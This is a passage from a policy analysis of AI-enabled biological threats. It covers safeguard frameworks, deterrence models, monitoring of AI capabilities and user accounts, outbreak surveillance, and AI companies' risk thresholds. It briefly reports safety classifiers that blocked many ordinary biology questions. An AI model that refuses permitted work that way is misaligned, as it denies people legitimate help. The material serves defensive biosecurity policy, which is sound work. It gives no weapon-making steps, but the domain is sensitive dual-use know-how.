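The division of a biological attack into planning and physical phases that Batalis describes comes from a policy toolkit by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). The toolkit also covers a second pathway, in which scientists doing legitimate research cause a laboratory accident. For each pathway, it lists the steps that lead to harm and the safeguards that could interrupt them, drawing on existing recommendations for American biosecurity.

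Comparing accidents with deliberate attacks shows which safeguards help with both. Better laboratory containment reduces the risk of accidents but does little to stop an attacker working outside any institution, while the capacity to treat the sick is useful after either. A government unsure how much AI will contribute to deliberate attacks can invest now in measures that help in both cases.

The method also exposes steps with no safeguards. CSET found that American oversight of risky research applies mainly to federally funded projects, so privately funded work faces fewer rules and officials know less about it. A company developing a biological AI tool with investors' money may fall into this gap. CSET also found that responsibilities are split among many departments and agencies, and that a framework clearly defining which biological outcomes are concerning would help make oversight effective.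 RAND's scores for viral changes could supply part of that framework, although they cover a small part of biology.

A list of intervention points shows where safeguards could go but does not rank them. Whether a safeguard works depends on who is trying to get past it.

### Matching safeguards to attackers

RAND's *Building a Defense-in-Depth Biosecurity Strategy for the AI Era* (August 2026) also assesses what different types of attacker could do at each step from ideation to weaponisation, then examines where safeguards would make those steps harder. RAND's *Biosecurity in the AI Era* (2026), a podcast with Guerra, describes three ways AI could help attackers: it could lower the barriers to acquiring a weapon, help people get around controls on materials, or make possible biological designs that do not exist in nature.

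Of the strategy's nine measures, four limit access to information, AI tools and materials, two detect misuse, and three are meant to deter attacks. The limits on AI tools include safeguards for open models and managed access to sensitive systems.

Access limits are most likely to work against lone individuals because they depend on other people's models, information and materials. If a chatbot refuses to help and a supplier rejects the order, they may have no alternative. The limits take away the means, so they don't rely on the person being rational or afraid of punishment.

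A state with its own scientists, laboratories and suppliers can avoid most of these limits. RAND puts well-funded groups in the same category as state programmes and suggests that they may be easier to discourage by raising the cost of an attack or the odds of getting caught. The reasoning can be written as a simple condition. An attack is attractive to someone who weighs the consequences if

p × B > C + q × F

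where p is the chance that the attack achieves its aim, B is how much the attacker values that aim, C is the cost of preparing it, q is the chance that others trace it to the attacker, and F is the cost of the punishment that would follow.

Suppose that, in arbitrary units, p × B is 10, C is 6 and q × F is 2 for every attacker. An attack is then worth 10 and costs 8. If access limits double the individual's preparation cost, C, to 12, the total cost rises to 14 and the attack is no longer attractive. The state's C stays at 6 because it doesn't need the restricted tools or suppliers. But if faster detection and treatment halve the chance of success, p, the attack is worth only 5 to the state and still costs 8. Better attribution raises q, which increases the total cost.

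The argument for deterring states therefore also supports preparedness. *Deterrence by Resilience*, a Harvard Belfer Center report led by Elizabeth Sherwood-Randall, likewise treats the ability to withstand an attack as part of preventing one. But these defences deter only attackers who know about them, believe in them and care about the result. Hiding its detection capacity may help a government catch more attackers while making it less able to deter them.

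Neither access limits nor deterrence works well against a wealthy apocalyptic group, which might get around some restrictions and might not fear retaliation. The Center for a New American Security's *AI and the Evolution of Biological National Security Risks* (2024) notes that apocalyptic groups are among the non-state actors that have attempted biological attacks, mostly with limited success. Against such a group, detecting preparations in time becomes much more important, and RAND's two detection measures are probably more useful than its division between individuals and states suggests.

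Detection is difficult because an attacker can spread the work over several companies. An AI developer might see an odd question and a DNA supplier an odd order, but neither would have enough reason to act. According to RAND's summary, reprinted in Homeland Security Newswire's *Building a Defense-in-Depth Biosecurity Strategy for the AI Era*, such signals form a recognisable pattern only when someone analyses them together. RAND concludes that this requires a central system for sharing information, which no single company or agency could provide.

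RAND recommends several layers of defence because an attacker could get around any one of them. If each of three independent layers stopped half of all attackers, one in eight would get past all three (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5). Many more could get through if the layers could fail for the same reason. For example, an attacker with access to a private laboratory might avoid several controls at once, and adding another control of the same kind would then achieve very little. RAND also warns that several of the nine measures would lose their effect if only the United States adopted them.

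RAND's strategy was designed for events at least ten times the scale of COVID-19. The number of deaths this implies depends on how COVID-19 deaths are counted. Guerra uses about 7 million confirmed deaths, which puts the threshold at about 70 million. CNAS cites an estimate of nearly 29 million, which would put it at nearly 290 million. Both thresholds are far above the 100,000 deaths in the forecasting surveys and Righetti's estimate of about 2.5 million for an epidemic that took off. Measures chosen for the largest disasters may not be the best ones for smaller attacks, which may also be more likely. An attack with a toxin, for example, would never reach the threshold because toxins do not spread from person to person.

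### An early list of what to watch

In August 2024 CNAS separated the capabilities that governments should monitor from the measures that they should take immediately. It thought that predicting exactly how and when catastrophic risks would develop was hopeless, but that four capabilities would matter most:

- the ability of general-purpose AI models to give effective instructions for advanced experiments
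- progress in cloud laboratories and automation that reduces the need for practical expertise
- research on how people's genes affect their susceptibility to infectious diseases
- precision engineering of viruses

Alongside monitoring, CNAS recommended stronger screening by cloud laboratories and DNA suppliers, regular tests of what general-purpose models can do in biology, investment in technical safeguards, and more flexible biodefence. These measures would be useful under a wide range of assumptions about AI. For the long term, it suggested that governments consider licensing a narrow set of biological AI tools if potentially catastrophic capabilities began to materialise.

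Three of the four capabilities have advanced since then, though unevenly, and the clearest change is in experimental instructions. CNAS judged that the models available when it wrote gave marginal help. By early 2026, Bengio and colleagues cited controlled studies and new benchmarks suggesting that AI systems help substantially more with weapons development than the internet alone, although they wanted larger studies to confirm this. The trial of laboratory novices that Parry and colleagues asked their forecasters about found no significant benefit, so it is not yet clear that better instructions improve beginners' practical results.

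Research is only partly automated. Several research groups have built AI agents, which carry out a series of steps with little supervision, to review literature, form hypotheses, design experiments and analyse data. Cloud laboratories have also become more useful, but people still have to oversee the physical work. Much of the need for laboratory expertise may therefore remain even when a capability reduces the expertise needed for planning.

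The evidence on viral engineering is mixed. Zakaria reports that researchers used AI to design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and that some of the resulting viruses worked in the laboratory. This goes beyond the capability that CNAS described, and RAND calls it a warning sign. But these viruses do not infect people, so designing them is weak evidence that the same methods would produce a human pathogen. The experts in NTI's review of spring 2026 saw continued refinement during that period but no fundamental shift.

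Of the four areas, genetic susceptibility has the least evidence of progress, and advances in the other three do not show that it has become more dangerous. CNAS was concerned that such research might eventually let states target particular groups, which would change their incentives. States have had little reason to use contagious weapons partly because the disease could spread to their own people. But CNAS also called targeted weapons speculative and noted that scientists might never overcome the technical obstacles.

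The list has held up fairly well as a guide to where to look, but it is much less useful for deciding when to act. CNAS did not specify how good experimental instructions would have to become, or what would show that a catastrophic capability had begun to materialise. Two officials could disagree about whether the AI-designed viruses meant that the condition for licensing had been met, and they could not settle it by consulting the list.

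### Where the methods can go wrong

All these methods depend on expert judgement. There is no record of AI-enabled biological attacks that could show whether Red tools contribute to more of them than Amber ones. A Red rating is therefore best read as a judgement that a tool could contribute substantially to misuse, and that someone should test this. It is not an estimate of the probability of an attack, so it cannot be used directly to calculate whether to restrict the tool a year early.

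Critics doubt that studying tools on their own tells us much. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* found that research on the subject was often speculative or limited in its methods and transparency. It called for a clear account of how AI would lead to harm and a robust way to test it. On this view, an impressive capability should count for little until someone shows that it makes a later step easier. The University of Cambridge's *Understanding AI-enabled biological threats* quotes a similar warning from the National Academies, which advise the US on science, that such tools "do not necessarily reduce the bottlenecks" between a digital design and a physical product.

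The criticism is fair when people treat a tool's score as a measure of overall danger. It applies less to using the Index for triage, because researchers can't test the whole path for all 1,131 tools and have to choose which to test. Waiting for proof of the whole path could also leave too little time to act on tools that developers are about to release irreversibly.

Scores also go out of date quickly. More than half of the 57 tools in the Index had appeared in the 18 months before the research, so a similar exercise a year and a half later might cover mostly new tools. A tool's score can rise without any change to the tool, for example when a chatbot becomes able to operate it for people who could not do so before. The danger can also fall if a new vaccine or a better screening method removes part of the advantage the tool would give an attacker. RAND acknowledges that existing assessments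 are "mostly static and descriptive", and its planned Risk Index Observatory is meant to update them continuously.

The Index does not name the 57 tools. This secrecy is easy to defend, because a public ranking of the most dangerous tools, with notes on which are free to download, would help attackers. But withholding the names makes the results harder to check or use. Outside researchers cannot dispute a tool's band, and an official who knows only that protein engineering contains many Red tools does not know whose work to examine.

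Manlangit, Hau Sorensen and colleagues (2026), in *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard*, ran into this problem when they tried to find out which rules apply to the tools. Protein engineering had the most tools needing action in the Index, so they built a replacement list from a public database of 361 protein models. They linked 42 to American institutions and 11 to British ones, but the database omitted some influential tools and classified others as general-purpose. Their paper came out of a short hackathon and is only weak evidence about regulation, but it shows that a public list is a poor substitute for the confidential one. Sharing the names with governments and a few independent reviewers would allow some checking without publishing a guide for attackers.

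A risk score also leaves out the benefits of the tool. If two tools are both Red, but one supports dozens of vaccine projects and the other has hardly any users, the same restriction would do much more harm in the first case. Zakaria lists cost–benefit analysis among the improvements future assessments need. Without it, readers of the Index can tell that a tool deserves attention, but not whether restricting it would be proportionate.

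The hardest problem for tool-by-tool scoring is that risks can arise from combinations. The Belfer Center attributes the danger to the combination of general-purpose models, biological datasets and manufacturing, each of which is useful on its own. Zakaria likewise warns that fixed categories miss risks at their boundaries. A tool that only a specialist can operate might deserve a low score by itself but a much higher one once an AI agent can run it for a beginner.

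In recent evaluations, AI agents could already choose among several biological tools and carry out the first steps of operating them, according to *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a brief from Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for the leading AI companies. Richard Moulange of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience expects this to become the normal way of working. In Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, he says people will put biological questions to an agent, which will call on a set of specialised tools and explain the results in ordinary language.

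Scoring every combination of tools is not feasible. The 57 tools in the Index form 1,596 pairs and 29,260 groups of three, and the full list of 1,131 forms 639,015 pairs. Most would be harmless or pointless, but an assessor would have to examine them to know which. A more practical approach is to start from a small number of harmful outcomes, as RAND's scoring of viral changes does, and test whether an agent with access to the common tools makes any of them easier to reach. The Index can still help assessors choose tools for such a test, provided they do not exclude every tool that scores low on its own.

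## What monitoring can detect and where it fails

A risk score describes a tool at one moment, so monitoring has to continue after the scoring is finished. It can track what AI systems can do, how people use them, or whether people are falling ill. Different people do each kind of monitoring, and their warnings take from seconds to years to arrive.

### Watching what AI can do

Developers, government institutes and independent researchers monitor AI capabilities by testing models, reading new papers and questioning specialists. A typical warning is a finding that a model can do something that used to require a rare expert. Developers can test a model before anyone else has it, while outsiders mostly have to wait for a release or a publication. Some developers have set capability thresholds that call for stronger safeguards.

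NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scans* are a public attempt to keep up with developments in AI and biology. Every six months, NTI reviews published papers, model evaluations and company disclosures, consults 10 to 20 experts, and asks a working group to comment on the draft. It invites both earlier and new participants, which makes it easier to tell whether differences between scans reflect changes in the field or in who took part.

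Even a half-yearly review can fall behind AI progress. The first edition, *AIxBio Horizon Scan Winter 2025-2026* (Teran, 2026), drew on discussions with 21 experts in late 2025, and NTI published the results the following March. The spring edition, *AIxBio Horizon Scan* (Teran, 2026), covered evidence collected up to 1 April and described steady, incremental progress. Later that month, Anthropic and OpenAI announced much stronger models, and Teran had to add a supplement about "step-changes" in what such models could do. The most striking advance was in cybersecurity, but both models also did better on biological tests.

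This delay affects the choice between monitoring and prevention. Suppose experts meet every six months and the report takes another three months to appear. If a capability emerges at a random time, the next meeting is three months away on average, so officials read about it after six months on average and nine at worst. The response lag in the rule for acting a year early includes this time. With the like-for-like survey figures (850 expected deaths avoided per year of protection, and a 0.3 chance that the capability appears), if the lag is six months longer, waiting leads to about 128 more expected deaths.

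Formal research usually takes even longer. One example from a Federation of American Scientists roundtable is research that tested models from 2022 and shaped policy in 2025. Such delays can be reasonable, since researchers need time to run a careful study and officials need time to absorb it. But officials then rely on evidence about three-year-old models, which will usually be too reassuring because later models are more capable. To address this, the Federation suggests a permanent testing programme that repeats its measurements as new models appear.

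RAND is developing the Risk Index Observatory to shorten the delay in assessing biological AI tools. Automated web searches would eventually find new tools in near-real time, and a specialised language model would use their technical descriptions to pick out the tools that experts should review first. The public would see summaries, and trusted governments would get detailed assessments, which should help officials learn which tools the Global Risk Index rated Red. RAND also plans a calculator that would estimate a model's risk and suggest safeguards, based on the model characteristics and release plans that developers enter. RAND does not intend the result to serve as a safety certificate.

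The Observatory's searches can only find what developers have made public. A technical description may exaggerate what a tool can do or omit a dangerous use, so reading it can't replace testing the tool. Timing is a bigger problem. If a university group publishes a paper and the model's weights on the same day, even an instant alert comes too late, because nobody can reverse the release. The calculator could help before publication, but only if developers choose to use it and answer accurately.

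Commercial secrecy creates another gap. Teran notes that companies such as Isomorphic Labs do not give outsiders access to their latest models, which may prevent some misuse but also makes the models' capabilities harder to see. These companies' lead may not last. Boltz-1, an open-source competitor to AlphaFold 3, appeared six months after it with comparable capabilities, although its developers used only a quarter of the computing power. If that pace is typical, people who notice a worrying capability in a closed tool have about six months to respond before an open equivalent appears, roughly the interval between two of NTI's scans.

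Experts may also disagree about what they have seen. Some of those Teran interviewed considered AI models that generate genomes revolutionary, while others found them underwhelming. Several experts consulted for the spring edition wanted governments to decide how much risk they would tolerate. Teran found that evaluation results could not lead to policy without that decision, a problem that more frequent scans would not solve.

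### Watching how people use AI

A company that runs an AI model on its own servers has access to its users' questions, the model's answers and any details users gave when opening their accounts. A classifier, software trained to recognise certain content, can check a request while the user waits. Working out the user's intent takes longer because a student, a vaccine researcher and an attacker might all ask the same question, so staff may have to read earlier conversations or look into who the person is.

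Companies report that this monitoring catches real cases of misuse. According to the Hindustan Times, Anthropic said in September 2026 that it had repeatedly shut down attempts at misuse, including research that could have supported work on biological weapons. This is the company's own account, and a count of the attempts it stopped would not show how many it missed.

The same newspaper describes how hard it is to avoid false alarms. Anthropic launched its Claude Fable 5 model with classifiers that blocked many ordinary biology questions, and in August it cut these false blocks by about 85%. Software that only flags requests for review can also flag harmless ones by mistake. The 85% figure doesn't measure whether the new classifiers catch as many dangerous requests as the old ones. A company can always reduce false alarms by making its detector less sensitive, at the risk of missing more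 attackers.

Account monitoring does not reach people who run an open model themselves, as the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out. If four of ten attackers did so, a perfect detector on company accounts would catch at most six. This gap is especially large for biological AI tools because many developers let users download them. But Teran reports that more companies now offer biological design through websites and other online services without releasing the model's weights. These services can keep the same kinds of records as a chatbot company.

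### Why most alarms would be false

Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms when attackers are very rare. Suppose a service has a million users, 10 of whom are malicious. Its detector flags 99% of the malicious users (its sensitivity) and only 0.1% of the innocent ones (its false-alarm rate). It therefore flags about 10 malicious users and about 1,000 innocent ones. Fewer than one in a hundred of the users it flags is malicious, even though it classifies almost all users correctly. Statisticians call this the base-rate problem.

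A second, independent check helps a great deal. Suppose a check on orders for laboratory materials flags 90% of malicious users and 1% of innocent ones, and the company investigates only people whom both checks flag.

| Group | Innocent people | Malicious people | Share who are malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| All users | 999,990 | 10 | 0.001% |
| Flagged by the first check | about 1,000 | about 10 | about 1% |
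| Flagged by both checks | about 10 | about 9 | about 47% |

The general rule uses odds, meaning the number of malicious people for each innocent one:

odds after a sign = odds before it × (sensitivity ÷ false-alarm rate)

The odds start at about 1 to 100,000. The first sign multiplies them by 0.99 ÷ 0.001, or 990, and the second by 0.9 ÷ 0.01, or 90, which gives about 9 malicious people for every 10 innocent ones. Better technology would help most by reducing false alarms. Halving the first detector's false-alarm rate would double the odds, while raising its sensitivity from 99% to 100% would hardly change them.

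The second check misses about one attacker in ten, which may be serious if that person is planning an epidemic. The company could miss fewer attackers by more closely watching accounts with only one flag, without treating their owners as suspects.

The calculation also depends heavily on the two signs being independent among innocent people, so that those who trigger one are no more likely than others to trigger the other. But a virologist may both ask a chatbot about viruses and order genetic material from them. If the second check flagged 30% of the innocent people flagged by the first, instead of 1%, about 300 would remain alongside the 9 attackers, and only about 3% of the remaining suspects would be malicious. A useful second sign therefore has to distinguish attackers from legitimate biologists, not just add evidence that someone works in biology.

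If the detector rechecked everyone each month and its errors were random, it would flag about 12,000 different innocent people over a year. These rates are invented, but they show why a company should not report every flagged user to the police. A single flag might justify another automated check, and two independent flags might justify a review by trained staff. Closing an account or contacting the authorities should normally require more specific evidence.

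### Pooling warning signs

The second sign will often be in another company's records, which is why RAND wants a central system for sharing warnings. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense compares this to cybersecurity, where companies and governments exchange information about threats. It says AI developers need to learn about biological threats from governments so that they can build safeguards, and government agencies need access to advanced models to understand what the models can do.

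American experience suggests that creating a central office is not enough. The Belfer Center reports that the National Biosurveillance Integration Center, part of the Department of Homeland Security, has been responsible for coordinating biological monitoring since 2007 but has not managed to combine the agencies' data. The Belfer Center attributes this partly to the office's lack of power to set binding rules for sharing data. It recommends a permanent team with security clearances in the health department, because public health staff seldom see intelligence about attackers and intelligence analysts seldom use current health data.

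Pooling has mixed effects on privacy. In the example, it reduces the number of innocent people under investigation from about 1,000 to about 10. But to find those 10, the AI company has to let someone else compare all 1,000 with a supplier's records. Those people may never learn of this, and a mistaken match could harm a scientist's career.

The law also limits what companies can share. The European Union's data protection rules require a legal basis for sharing personal data and generally restrict its use to purposes compatible with the purpose for which it was collected. American law restricts when communications providers may disclose the content of private messages, with an exception for emergencies that threaten death or serious injury. It is less clear how these rules apply to chatbots, and a vague suspicion about a biology question would not obviously count as an emergency. The companies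 may also be subject to different countries' laws.

The Belfer Center has proposed privacy rules for public health monitoring that include limits on how long authorities keep data, records of who has looked at it, and independent oversight. These safeguards would also suit account data. But the Belfer Center would also ban using health monitoring data for law enforcement unless a statute explicitly allows it. That ban could not apply unchanged to a system for finding attackers, so legislators would have to specify which crimes justify police access.

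On balance, the gain in accuracy supports sharing a narrow set of serious warnings. Companies could compare only accounts that their own checks had already flagged, disclose conversations only after a match, and promptly delete the rest. Almost all of the gain in the example comes from comparing the 1,000 or so users whom the first check flagged, so it does not support pooling the records of all million users. Even narrow sharing would work only if companies could tell that two accounts belonged to the same person, which an attacker has good reason to make difficult.

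### Watching for outbreaks

Health authorities can notice that people are ill without knowing who is planning an attack. They draw on several sources with different delays. The table uses the Belfer Center's account of American systems and its examples from COVID-19.

| What authorities monitor | What counts as a warning | How long it takes | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency department visits | An unusual rise in certain symptoms | Only after enough people have sought treatment | A new disease may look like a common one |
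| Wastewater | Rising levels of a pathogen's genetic material | Four to seven days before a surge in COVID-19 cases | Mostly finds pathogens that authorities already test for |
| Genomes from patient samples | An unfamiliar pathogen or a new variant | First complete coronavirus genome shared within 48 hours of the first identifying sequences | Someone has to sequence the right sample |
| Air samples, under the BioWatch programme | Genetic signs of a known threat agent | 12 to 36 hours after capture | Covers fixed locations and known agents |

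COVID-19 showed how easily hospital data can mislead. The virus reached the United States during the influenza season, and doctors did not routinely test whether people with flu-like symptoms had the flu, so the first cases went unnoticed among ordinary winter illnesses. Later genetic analysis suggested that the virus was spreading in several American cities by late January 2020, weeks before public health authorities acted.

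Wastewater monitoring avoids some of these delays because infected people shed the pathogen's genetic material whether or not they see a doctor. If infections double every three days, a lead of four to seven days lets authorities act when there are 2.5 to 5 times fewer infections. But researchers measured this lead for a virus they already knew to look for, so it isn't evidence that wastewater monitoring would have found COVID-19 a week before hospitals noticed the first unusual pneumonia.

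The American government spent about $500 million on wastewater monitoring between 2021 and 2024. The Belfer Center's report gives both 42% and 47% as the share of the population covered by the monitoring, so the cost was roughly $3 to $4 per person covered over the four years. Extending the system would cost more per person, because the existing sites are mostly large city treatment plants and the people not yet covered live in smaller communities.

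The Belfer Center wants every site to adopt metagenomic sequencing within five years to detect unfamiliar pathogens. This method reads all the genetic material in a sample instead of testing for a list of known organisms. It is much more expensive than current tests, and analysts need a long record of what is normal at each site to recognise something unusual. It also picks up human DNA, which laboratories would have to remove to protect privacy. The UK government's *Biosecurity Frontiers Competition Slides* (2026) list a related use, metagenomics for rapid bedside detection, among the successes of its biological security strategy.

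Fast sequencing is useful only once someone has a suspicious sample. Chinese scientists shared the coronavirus genome on 10 January 2020, soon after they identified the virus. But the virus had probably been circulating in Wuhan for weeks before China reported the outbreak to the World Health Organization on 31 December 2019. International rules require governments to report such events, but nobody can enforce those rules, and an early report may damage a country's trade and its leaders' standing.

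BioWatch, which began in 2003, is the closest thing the United States has to an alarm for biological attacks. It uses about 600 air collectors in more than 30 jurisdictions. Participants in the Federation of American Scientists roundtable discussed its history of false positives, often caused by harmless, naturally occurring microbes. These false alarms reduced trust in the system and made a rapid response harder.

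BioWatch has the same base-rate problem as account monitoring. If 600 collectors each provided one sample a day, laboratories would test 219,000 samples a year. A false-alarm rate of one in 10,000 would produce about 22 false alarms, probably in a year with no attack. Repeating the test might not help, because a natural microbe with a similar genetic signature could trigger it again. Officials would need a different kind of evidence, such as unusual illness in the same area.

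### Why outbreak monitoring cannot stop an attack

By the time a pathogen appears in wastewater or hospitals, people have already caught it. BioWatch might detect an agent before anyone feels ill, but only after its release. Early detection can still save many lives because doctors can treat people sooner. If the disease spreads from person to person, isolating the first patients may also prevent a much larger outbreak. With a toxin or a disease that doesn't spread between people, most of the benefit comes from faster treatment and from keeping others away from the source.

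Detection also achieves little if nobody can act on it. The United States and South Korea both confirmed their first COVID-19 case on 20 January 2020. South Korea already had a procedure for approving tests in an emergency, and private laboratories were soon using the approved tests. In the United States, the only authorised test was faulty, and regulators did not let other laboratories use their own until late February. The Belfer Center points out that the two countries had the same testing technology but different institutions.

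Even apart from the harm it does, an outbreak is a poor trigger for restricting AI, because officials would first have to establish that it was deliberate. Investigators took more than a decade to trace a 1979 anthrax release in the Soviet Union to a laboratory accident, and almost seven years to attribute the 2001 anthrax letters in the United States to a particular scientist. Scientists still dispute the origin of COVID-19. After a deliberate attack, investigators would also have to find out whether the attacker had used AI and whether it had made a difference. A government that promised to restrict AI tools after the first AI-enabled attack might therefore not know for years that one had happened.

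### The case for investing in detection and response

Some experts want governments to put much more weight on withstanding attacks. *Deterrence by Resilience*, the Belfer Center's August 2026 report, argues that dangerous capabilities are spreading to too many people and places for restriction to contain them. The AI models, data and factories behind these capabilities also support medicine and defence, so tight restrictions could slow the development of vaccines and better detection. Threats of punishment may not deter an attacker who expects to remain anonymous, but resilience can.

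The Belfer Center's report supports adding resilience to prevention. The Center wants international guardrails for AI in biology but advises scepticism about how well they will work. It also recommends compulsory testing of advanced models and compulsory synthesis screening, so its report gives little support for replacing restrictions with better hospitals.

The argument for monitoring is strongest when it includes natural disease, because the benefit then doesn't depend on anyone using AI to make a weapon. The International Monetary Fund estimated that COVID-19 cost the world about $13.8 trillion in lost output through 2024. If the chance of another pandemic on that scale were 2% a year, the average loss would be $276 billion a year. Wastewater monitoring, at its recent cost of about $125 million a year, would pay for itself if it reduced that loss by 0.05%. A system ten times as expensive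 would need to reduce it by 0.5%. This calculation compares worldwide losses with one country's spending, so it overstates the return to the United States alone, but the margin is wide.

In October 2026 Britain announced an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of public money. According to the government's description, republished by The St. Kitts Nevis Observer, the lab will initially work on detecting emerging threats earlier and speeding up the development of vaccines and treatments. It will be an independent non-profit organisation that works with government agencies. Reid (2026), in *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab*, sees it as part of a British strategy of setting up institutions outside existing departments to study and use AI.

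OpenAI and Anthropic have together promised the lab up to £200 million in model credits, computing power, technical support and model access rather than cash. This help may be valuable for designing treatments, but it cannot pay for sewage samples or nurses. It also gives the lab a reason to stay on good terms with companies whose products contribute to the risk. TechRadar's *The UK government wants to invest £100 million* quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, arguing that no company can deal with new biological threats alone and that society as a whole must respond. He is probably right, but his company also benefits if governments concentrate on responding to attacks instead of restricting AI models.

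The wider British package also funds monitoring of both AI capabilities and outbreaks. Eastern Eye's *UK to spend £100m on AI biosecurity lab amid rising threat concerns* lists another £65 million for biological surveillance and medical countermeasures, and £120 million for the AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models. The lab is too new to have produced results, and Eastern Eye reported that details of its remit and operations had yet to emerge.

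### Whether the response would come in time

The main objection to relying on resilience is that a contagious disease can spread faster than people can respond. The Belfer Center accepts much of this, describing biology as favouring the attacker because pathogens multiply by themselves while defence is slow and expensive. It warns that the chance to contain an outbreak cheaply may last only days. Vaccines take much longer. Even after the fastest vaccine development in history, Britain began vaccinating the public against COVID-19 only in December 2020, eleven months after scientists shared the virus's genome.

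O'Prey and Teran, in *Safeguarding Against Global Catastrophe*, describe an exercise at the Munich Security Conference in February 2025 in which senior leaders responded to a fictional attack. In the scenario, an extremist group used AI to engineer a virus that caused more than 850 million cases and 60 million deaths. Two of the exercise's findings were that existing security arrangements were not equipped for such a threat and that governments should act soon to prevent it. The exercise is weak evidence of how likely such an attack is, because its designers decided in advance that the attack would succeed. But it illustrates how little early detection might achieve once a disease has spread around the world.

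Unstable funding also weakens monitoring. American spending on outbreak monitoring rises after a crisis and falls once people lose interest, but a strategy that depends on resilience needs funding through many quiet years when its benefits are hard to see. The national wastewater system began with emergency funds and has never had a permanent budget. The Belfer Center proposes a dedicated fund with contracts of five to ten years, partly because analysts cannot establish what is normal at a site if monitoring keeps stopping.

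Better response would also reduce the value of restricting AI. In the rule for acting a year early, halving the deaths from an epidemic halves L, so the like-for-like survey figure for a two-year lag falls from 510 expected deaths to 255. Some expensive restrictions would then no longer be worthwhile. Prevention reduces the value of preparing for deliberate attacks, but a government still needs detection and response for natural epidemics. It therefore has good reason to fund them whatever it decides about AI. It also has good reason to reserve its most burdensome restrictions for AI capabilities that could cause an epidemic too fast for that response to contain.

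## Triggers that turn monitoring into prevention

Monitoring leads to prevention only if someone has decided beforehand which finding will change the policy. An if-then rule records that decision by naming the sign to watch for, the person who must respond, and the step that person must take.

A usable rule specifies five things: a sign, such as a model's ability to guide a beginner through laboratory work; a test of whether the sign has appeared; the person who judges the result; the action that person must then take; and the deadline for taking it. CNAS's list of capabilities to watch had signs but no tests. Without a deadline, officials can accept that the sign has appeared and still put off acting.

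### Training data as an early sign

The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) recommends an "if-then" strategy for biological AI tools that begins with data. Most of the underlying rules of biology are unknown, so a biological model has to learn patterns from experiments. AlphaFold, for example, learned from about 200,000 protein structures in a public database. A chess program, by contrast, can improve without new data because the rules of chess are fully known. Biological data must exist before anyone can train a model on it, so officials who monitor the data may get a warning before there is a model to test.

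Under the recommendation, the US Department of Defense and the AI Safety Institute (since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation) would track data and capabilities. If a certain dataset appeared, they would monitor for a related capability, and if that capability appeared, they would watch for a harmful output. For example, good data linking viral genetics to how outbreaks spread would prompt evaluators to look for new models of transmissibility.

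Neither step restricts anything. Even the most serious example, a model that could predictably generate a new working virus, leads only to an assessment of the weapons risk. The National Academies want thresholds that would activate both risk assessment and mitigation, but the agencies would have to set them, so the recommendation describes monitoring in detail without specifying what would trigger prevention.

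*The "If-Then" Approach to AI Biosecurity* (2025), a commentary from the University of Virginia, praises the strategy because it avoids premature restrictions that could hold back vaccines and basic research. Waiting to impose restrictions would become a weakness if dangerous capabilities arrived before the agencies had agreed on thresholds.

Data can also fail to give early warning. Private companies do not have to deposit their data in national repositories, so officials may never learn that an important dataset exists. They may also not know which data to watch. The National Academies acknowledge that it is hard to tell which features of the training data lead a model to a risky prediction.

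The length of the warning that data provide is also unpredictable. The Protein Data Bank, which AlphaFold was trained on, opened in 1971, but AlphaFold's breakthrough in predicting protein structures came only in 2020. Filling the database took much of that time, but the breakthrough also needed new methods. A better method could similarly produce a dangerous capability from data that have been public for years, with no new dataset to serve as a warning. Data are therefore a good reason to start testing models but not to restrict them. They are also less informative about general-purpose AI models, which learn much of their biology from ordinary scientific text.

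### The companies' thresholds

AI companies have gone further in tying a finding to an action. The Frontier Model Forum describes a consensus threshold that a model crosses if it significantly increases non-experts' ability to create biological threats. OpenAI calls its version "High". Its next level, "Critical", covers helping experts develop new kinds of threat, according to *AI and biological risk*, a set of forecasts on the Alignment Forum.

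In July 2025 OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that could carry out tasks on a computer, as High in biology. It called this a precaution because it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm. Anthropic had made a similar decision that May, when it released Claude Opus 4 with safeguards called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). Anthropic explained that as its models did better in tests, it could "no longer confidently rule out" that they would help people with basic scientific training develop weapons.

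Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) sets two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, usually called CB-1 and CB-2.

| | CB-1 | CB-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Who gains | People with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree | A team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes |
| What the model does | Significantly helps them obtain and use a known type of weapon | Replaces a leading specialist, one of perhaps a few hundred, whom the team would otherwise need for a new weapon |
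| Possible harm | Catastrophic | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse |
| What Anthropic plans for itself | Safeguards at least as strong as ASL-3 | The same strength of safeguards over more kinds of use, and advice to policymakers on detection and response |
| What Anthropic recommends for every developer | A strong argument that the model will not make individuals and small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe | The same argument for well-resourced attackers, probably with much stronger security |

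Anthropic expects to keep meeting its own industry-wide recommendation for CB-1. It does not say this about CB-2, where the harm could be greater, so its commitment there is looser.

Anthropic already treats several of its models as having reached CB-1. Before releasing Claude Mythos 5.1 in 2026, it concluded that the model had not reached CB-2. *Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside assessment posted on the forum LessWrong, agreed that this conclusion was probably right, based on the public evidence.

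### The "cannot rule out" standard

OpenAI and Anthropic took on the burden of proof when they added safeguards because they could not rule out danger. The strong form of the precautionary principle assigns the burden in the same way, but the companies' standard applies only to models that come close to a threshold.

A simple condition shows how much doubt is enough to justify a safeguard. Let p be the probability, after testing, that a model is dangerous, S the cost of the safeguard, and H the harm it would prevent if the model is dangerous. The safeguard is worthwhile if

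p > S ÷ H

Suppose a filter costs 1 unit and would prevent 50 units of harm if the model is dangerous. The filter is worthwhile whenever the chance of danger exceeds 2%. If withholding the model gave the same protection at a cost of 20 units, the chance would have to exceed 40%. A company can therefore, without contradiction, add a filter on weak evidence and demand much stronger evidence before it cancels a release.

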